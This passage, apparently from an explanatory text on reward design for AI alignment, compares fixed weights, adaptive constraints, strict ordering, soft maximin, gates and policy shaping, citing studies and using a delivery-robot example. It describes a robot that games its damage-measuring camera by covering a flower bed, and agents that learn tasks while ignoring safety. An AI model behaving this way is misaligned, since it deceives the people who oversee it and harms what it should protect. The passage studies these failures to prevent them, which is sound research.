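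The agent also applied what it had learned to rules that were not in its training. In one set of 32 new tasks, it had to publish work with up-to-date evidence, and the rules for that evidence changed partway through. The copy trained on the task reward alone completed 53 per cent of attempts without a violation, and the copy trained with the penalty completed 89 per cent. Both did all the work, so they would have scored the same on a test that checked only the finished product.

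The benefit varied with how the new rules arose. In a harder version, the approval the agent was waiting for also changed what it had to do before publishing, and an agent could easily take that approval as permission to go ahead. Safe completions rose from 27 to 63 per cent, so the copy trained with the penalty still failed in more than a third of attempts. Shen kept the weight at 1 throughout. A larger weight might have further reduced violations on the training tasks, but those tasks contained no approvals that created new duties, so the agent would have had no examples of them to learn from.

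## Constraints, strict ordering and other ways to give alignment priority

A fixed alignment weight sets how much task reward can make up for a loss of alignment reward, but the designer learns only after training how much alignment that weight produces. Other methods let designers state the priority more directly, as a limit on violations, an order of importance, a cut-off below which only safety counts, or a rule that overrides the trained policy as it acts. Each solves some of the problems of a fixed weight, but most still require someone to choose a limit, tolerance or scale.

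### A limit and a weight that adapts

A constraint fixes the level of alignment and leaves the exchange rate open. The agent maximises $V_T$ subject to $V_A \ge c$. Suppose the gardener will accept an average of one crushed square per trip, so $c=-1$. The usual training method starts from the Lagrangian,

$$L = V_T + \lambda\,(V_A - c),$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ acts as an alignment weight that changes during training. After each round of training, the algorithm sets

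$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(c - V_A)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The weight rises while the agent violates the limit and falls when the agent has room to spare.

Suppose the flower-bed robot starts with $\lambda=0$ and $\eta=0.1$. It drives straight across, so $V_A$ is −4, which is 3 below the limit, and the first update raises the weight from 0 to 0.3. After six updates the weight is 1.8, above the threshold of 1.5, and the robot switches to going round. $V_A$ is now 1 above the limit, so the weight falls by 0.1 per update until it drops below 1.5 and the robot drives across again.

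At each moment the robot maximises an ordinary weighted sum, because $\lambda c$ is the same for every policy. Ramirez and colleagues accordingly treat a fixed penalty as the special case where the step size is zero.

In the long run, the robot drives across the bed in a quarter of the training rounds and goes around it in the rest. This is also the best mixture the limit allows. A robot that crosses the bed on a random quarter of its trips crushes one square on average and has a task value of 9.5, while the best deterministic policy within the limit, going around, has a task value of 8. But training produces only one final policy, and if it stops when the weight is 1.4, the robot crushes four squares on every trip.

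If the gardener will accept no damage, $c$ is 0 and the weight rises by 0.4 per update. After four updates it reaches 1.6, the robot goes round, and the weight stops changing. The algorithm finds a sufficient weight in a single run, without computing the convex hull.

This works only if the agent can meet the limit and still do its job. If a wheel slips on one trip in 1,000, going round violates a limit of zero by 0.001, so the weight keeps rising. Once it passes 28,000, the robot stays at the gate. A limit of −0.01 would let it keep delivering. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing is often a sign that no policy can satisfy the constraint.

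Constraints can also fail to prevent rare harm. If the limit is one collision in ten million trips, the one-in-a-million risk of crossing the driveway is ten times too high. But if the robot has no collisions in training, the measured violation is zero, so the multiplier doesn't rise.

### How much easier a limit is to tune

In the classifier experiment, none of the 20 fixed coefficients hit the 70 per cent target. Ramirez and colleagues also used those 20 numbers as step sizes for an adaptive multiplier, and 15 of them hit the target. The other five were so small that the multiplier did not grow enough before training ended. Each adaptive run took about 5 per cent longer than a run with a fixed penalty. In another case, a systematic search for the fixed penalty that would remove half of a network's parameters took seven training runs.

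The plain update does not always converge. It fails on the cosine example, where no weight makes the desired choice the best one. Ramirez and colleagues solved this by adding a term that damps the multiplier's oscillations, and the method then found the right answer at every limit they tested. The damping needs tuning, and a model that meets a limit on its training data may still break it on new data.

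Searching for fixed weights gets much harder as the number of requirements grows. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated video-game character to reach a goal. It had to look at a marker 90 per cent of the time, stay off lava 99 per cent of the time and avoid running out of energy 99 per cent of the time. They tried every combination of seven weights for each requirement, ranging from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward.

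| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met them all and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

When the only requirement was to look at the marker, the character met it at all seven weights, because looking at the marker hardly interferes with walking to the goal. Lava is often in the way, so a low weight on lava led the character to ignore it and a high weight distracted the character from the goal. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the failure of all 343 runs partly to each added requirement narrowing the set of acceptable policies. A finer search might have found a good combination between the values tried.

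Roy and colleagues then gave the agent the required frequencies directly and let multipliers set the weights. The agent could handle each of five requirements alone, but with all five at once it satisfied them all and never learned to reach the goal, like the robot that waits at the gate. They fixed this by making success a sixth requirement, to be met in 99 per cent of episodes, and using its multiplier to increase the weight on the task reward. The agent then met all the requirements and reached the goal. These agents trained for 10 million steps, compared with 3 million in the grid search, so the comparison is not perfectly fair.

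The remedy gives the task the same priority as the alignment requirements during training. The agent can break the rules for a while to learn the task, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a real setting such as a hospital corridor.

Roy and colleagues also showed that an adaptive weight can destabilize training. For 7.5 million steps they required the agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and then switched to a requirement the agent could meet. The adaptive weight grew without limit, the agent's value estimates diverged and its performance collapsed. When they rescaled the weights to add up to 1, training stayed stable.

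### Limits for language models

In 2024 Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which applies an adaptive multiplier to language models. One learned model scores how helpful an answer is and another scores how harmful it is. The weight on harm rises while the average harm score is above a limit and falls while it is below, so the developers do not have to guess what the weight should be.

The limit applies to an average, however. Suppose harmless answers have a harm score of −1 and dangerous ones have a score of 5. A model that gives one dangerous answer in ten averages −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero. Developers who care about the number of dangerous answers could score each dangerous answer as 1 and every other answer as 0, and limit the average of those scores. Roy and colleagues build their requirements this way, so each limit is a frequency.

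### Strict ordering

Strict ordering removes the exchange rate between task and alignment rewards. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Joar Skalse and three colleagues at Oxford, gives an algorithm that estimates the alignment value and the task value of each action separately. In each state, the agent finds the highest alignment estimate and discards every action whose alignment estimate is more than a tolerance $\tau$ below it. It then takes the remaining action with the highest task estimate.

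At the gate, with a tolerance of 0.1, the robot rules out driving across the bed and cutting the corner. That leaves going round or waiting, and it chooses to go round. It would make the same choice if crossing the bed were worth a million points, so increasing the task reward cannot lead to a violation, although it could with a fixed weight.

The robot that slips once in 1,000 trips would wait at the gate with no tolerance, but it delivers the parcel with a tolerance of 0.01. The tolerance applies to every decision, so small losses can add up. Skalse and colleagues prove that the total loss of alignment value is eventually at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01 per decision, the total loss could be up to 1.

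The proof that the algorithm finds the strictly best policy requires a tolerance above zero but smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions. Designers generally cannot know that difference in advance. At the driveway, the difference is at most one millionth, so the agent's estimates would have to be at least that accurate. Strict ordering therefore avoids the need for an enormous weight, but the agent must still observe rare harm.

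Skalse and colleagues also have a version for policy gradients, the usual choice for large models. It trains for alignment until that stops improving, records the level reached, and treats that level as a minimum while it trains for the task. The algorithm enforces this minimum with an adaptive multiplier, so at each step it still maximises a weighted sum. Designers do not need to know beforehand how much safety is attainable, as they would with an ordinary constraint.

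A strict order also has a theoretical advantage over a constraint. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that with a strict order, in a finite environment with discounting, some deterministic policy is best from every starting state. With a constraint, the best policy may have to randomise and may change with the starting state.

Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with three constrained ones in three simulated environments, running each algorithm ten times. In a large grid with unsafe squares, where a random push moved the agent on one step in ten, the value-based version was the safest but earned no reward. The two policy-gradient versions were about as safe as two of the constrained algorithms and earned more than either. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart without leaving a safe region, the value-based version earned the most reward of the safer algorithms. The policy-gradient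 versions earned less because they reduced violations more aggressively.

In the third environment, a car had to cross a busy junction. Every algorithm had about as many collisions as a car that acted at random, but the cars still learned to reach their destination more often. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, because an agent that cannot improve its first objective goes on to improve the second. This is worrying if the first objective is safety, because the agent learns to do its job without learning to do it safely, and designers who look only at the task score would see steady progress.

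### Thresholds and noisy estimates

Vamplew's group combined strict ordering with a threshold in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*. Their alignment reward tracks how far the environment has moved from a reference state. In the test with doors, the agent loses a point when it leaves a door open and regains it if it closes the door, so only lasting changes count. The agent first raises its alignment value up to the threshold, then chooses among the remaining actions the one that is best for the task. The six-move route leaves doors open and fails the threshold, and the agent prefers the eight-move route to the ten-move one, as the designers wanted.

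The experiments also showed that strict ordering is sensitive to noisy estimates. Suppose going round and waiting both have a true alignment value of 0, but the robot has estimated them from limited experience as −0.02 and 0. Under strict ordering with no tolerance, the robot waits because of that error, although going round is worth 28 more on the task. In a weighted sum with an alignment weight of 100, the same error lowers the score for going round by only 2 points, so the robot still delivers. A tolerance of 0.05 would make the robot ignore the error under strict ordering, but it would also let the robot accept a real alignment loss of 0.05.

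Q-learning makes such errors worse because it builds its estimates from the highest estimated value in the next state, which tends to be too high. An unsafe action with a true value of −1.05 may be estimated at −0.98 and pass a threshold of −1, after which only its task value matters.

Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a second problem that would remain even if the averages were perfectly accurate. In their example, each outcome has three rewards, and the designers score it as twice the first reward minus the product of the other two. One action leads to (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and both outcomes score 9. The other action always leads to (8, −3, −3), which scores 7. The agent picks the second action because it stores the average of the first action's outcomes, (7, −3, −3), which scores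 5.

Almost every agent in the experiment made this mistake. The experiment covered a range of learning rates, with 100 trials at each, and all but one of the trials with a rate of 0.7 or less ended with the worse action. An agent can make the same mistake even when the environment involves no chance, if it breaks ties at random between two later actions that score equally well. A weighted sum doesn't have this problem because it is linear.

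Agents with a threshold can also stop working while they learn. In one test, an agent carries bottles along a corridor and may drop and break one when it holds two. Smith and colleagues found that an agent with a threshold sometimes stopped improving at its task around the 2,000th episode and caught up only around the 4,000th. They suggest that its random exploration made every way of finishing the job look too risky. As it explored less, the risk fell and it started work again.

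### Soft maximin

To avoid such stalls, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, replaced the threshold with a smooth curve. Maximin means improving whichever objective is doing worst. Their main function softens this by transforming each value $x$ and adding up the results:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases}\ln(x+1) & x>0\\ 1-e^{-x} & x\le 0\end{cases}$$

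Gains count for less and less as they grow, while losses count for exponentially more. The flower-bed robot example shows how this works and how much it depends on units.

| Policy | $V_T$ | $V_A$ | Total score | Total if each square costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the bed | 14 | −4 | −50.9 | 2.22 |
| Over a corner of the bed | 10 | −2 | −4.0 | 2.18 |
| Round the bed | 8 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.20 |
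| Wait at the gate | −20 | 0 | −485 million | −485 million |

With the original penalties, the robot prefers going round by a wide margin, and it would still do so if driving across were worth a thousand points. It also overwhelmingly prefers going round to waiting, because failing at the task is a loss too. Alignment therefore has no special priority, and the robot would rather crush 19 squares of flowers, for a score of about −178 million, than fail to deliver.

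The last column shows that the scale still matters. If the designers subtract a tenth of a point per square, the robot drives straight across. In an essay on multi-objective learning, Smith and colleagues list the calibration of objectives as an open problem. They also warn that an agent with many objectives and a very cautious curve might never act, though they suggest this could be a good time for it to ask a person.

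The soft maximin agent learned faster than the thresholded one in the bottle task, but its advantage was small in a wider set of tests, which used four environments and multiplied the alignment reward by factors from 0.01 to 100. During learning, it did better in 5 of the 16 rescaled cases and worse in 2, although Smith and colleagues had expected it to cope much better with changes of scale. After training, the two agents reached the same level in three of the four original environments, and the thresholded agent generally did better in the fourth. The weighted sum in these tests gave both rewards equal weight, so the results do not show how a tuned weight would have done.

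### Gates

A gate uses the safety score alone as the reward when safety is in doubt, and the helpfulness score alone otherwise. Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models this way in 2023. The reward was the safety score if the developers had marked the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe answers, or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score.

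No amount of helpfulness can make up for safety below the cut-off. Once the model is above it, extra safety adds no reward, so the model has no incentive to refuse ordinary prompts. This addresses two objections to a large fixed weight, that helpfulness can still outweigh safety when the stakes are high and that the model loses useful behaviour.

But a gate of this kind does not put safety strictly first. Suppose an answer to an ordinary prompt has a safety score of 0.14, so its reward is 0.14. A perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets a reward of 0.05, so training favours the unsafe answer. Designers can prevent this by subtracting 1 from the reward of every answer that fails the gate, which ranks them all below the answers that pass.

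More recent reward designs use related ideas. Jiang and colleagues multiply safety by helpfulness, which acts as a soft gate. The version of GDPO that gave the length reward only for correct answers used correctness as a gate. All of these still need a varied sample of answers.

### Correcting the policy when it acts

Designers can also leave the trained policy alone and correct its choices afterwards. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, tested this on agents that defend a simulated computer network against an attacker. The task reward deducts points for compromised machines but ignores the servers that matter most for confidentiality, integrity and availability. A second, alignment policy favours actions that protect those servers. When the agent acts, it mixes the two:

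$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{task}}(a) + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{align}}(a).$$

Because $\alpha$ mixes probabilities instead of rewards, operators can change it during an attack without retraining. Its effect is also more predictable than that of a reward weight. If the task policy takes a forbidden action 80 per cent of the time and the alignment policy never does, the mixture takes it 40 per cent of the time at $\alpha=0.5$ and 8 per cent of the time at $\alpha=0.9$. The risk disappears only at $\alpha=1$, where the agent ignores what it learned about the task.

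Mujtaba and colleagues compared this with adding a weighted alignment bonus to the reward during training. They measured alignment as the share of steps on which the agent chose an action that protected the relevant servers. Agents trained with the bonus scored about 0.91 on a network of 16 machines, but their score fell towards zero as the network grew to 61. Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that the bonus became too sparse, or too small beside the task reward, for the agent to learn from. The shaped policy with $\alpha=1$ scored about 1.0 at every size but lost a substantial amount of task reward.

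The score is near-perfect partly because it counts the same kind of action that the alignment policy is designed to choose. On the small network, agents trained with the bonus often prevented the most damage to the servers and lost less task reward. The strongest evidence for shaping is therefore that it kept working on larger networks, where training with the bonus failed.

To limit the loss in task performance, Mujtaba and colleagues also tried an adaptive rule that sets $\alpha$ to 1 when a protected server is under attack and to 0 otherwise. Its alignment score was only about 0.52, barely above the 0.51 for a constant $\alpha$ of 0.5. The rule was more useful than that score suggests, because the agent had no need to protect servers that nobody was attacking. Within 20 steps, it cut the damage to confidentiality or integrity almost to zero, though it was less successful at protecting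 availability.

The rule reacts only after an attack has succeeded, so each server is unprotected for at least one step. That may be tolerable when the agent can restore the server, but such a rule would be useless for preventing irreversible harm, such as hitting a child, because the agent would switch to its alignment policy only afterward.

### When a tuned fixed weight is good enough

A fixed weight suits preferences that people are willing to trade off, as Ramirez and colleagues accept. For example, someone who would wait a little longer for parcels in return for a quieter delivery robot has an exchange rate between noise and delay in mind.

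A fixed weight is also reasonable for a firm requirement if designers can find a large enough value and check the result. In the test with doors, closing them takes two extra moves and leaving them open loses one point of alignment, so any weight above 2 is enough. Roy and colleagues met their single marker requirement with every weight they tried. Shen's office agent broke far fewer rules with a weight of 1. In cases like these, violations are common enough for training to discourage them, and the gain from breaking a rule has a known limit.

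The case for an alternative to a weighted sum is stronger when several requirements interfere with one another, when the task reward may grow after deployment, or when designers must promise a particular level of safety.

### The same alignment reward underneath

None of these methods repairs a wrong alignment reward. The hospital counted every collision equally, although it considered a collision in the playroom worse than one in a corridor. Suppose it now limits the robot to 0.001 expected collisions per day, with one blood delivery and one chance to take the playroom shortcut each day. The best policy takes the shortcut every day and skips one blood delivery in a hundred, because the shortcut earns ten times as much per expected collision. Strict ordering does no better, because any tolerance large enough to allow the blood delivery also allows the shortcut.

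A limit can sometimes reduce the harm from an error, because the agent gains nothing by doing better than the limit requires. In the earlier example, the camera wrongly deducted half a point when the robot went round the flower bed and recorded no damage when the robot hid the bed under a plastic sheet. If the designers allow one point of measured damage per trip, the robot has no reason to use the sheet. It drives across the bed on one trip in seven and goes round on the rest. If they insist on zero measured damage, it covers the bed every time, as it would under strict ordering with a small tolerance.

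The looser limit works only because covering the bed and going round it takes longer than going round alone. Suppose the robot learns to lay the sheet and drive straight over it. That takes nine time steps, for a task value of 11, which is better than going round. The camera still detects no damage, so the measured alignment value is perfect. Any sufficient weight, any limit, strict ordering and soft maximin would all lead the robot to use the sheet, and a gate that relied on the camera would allow this.
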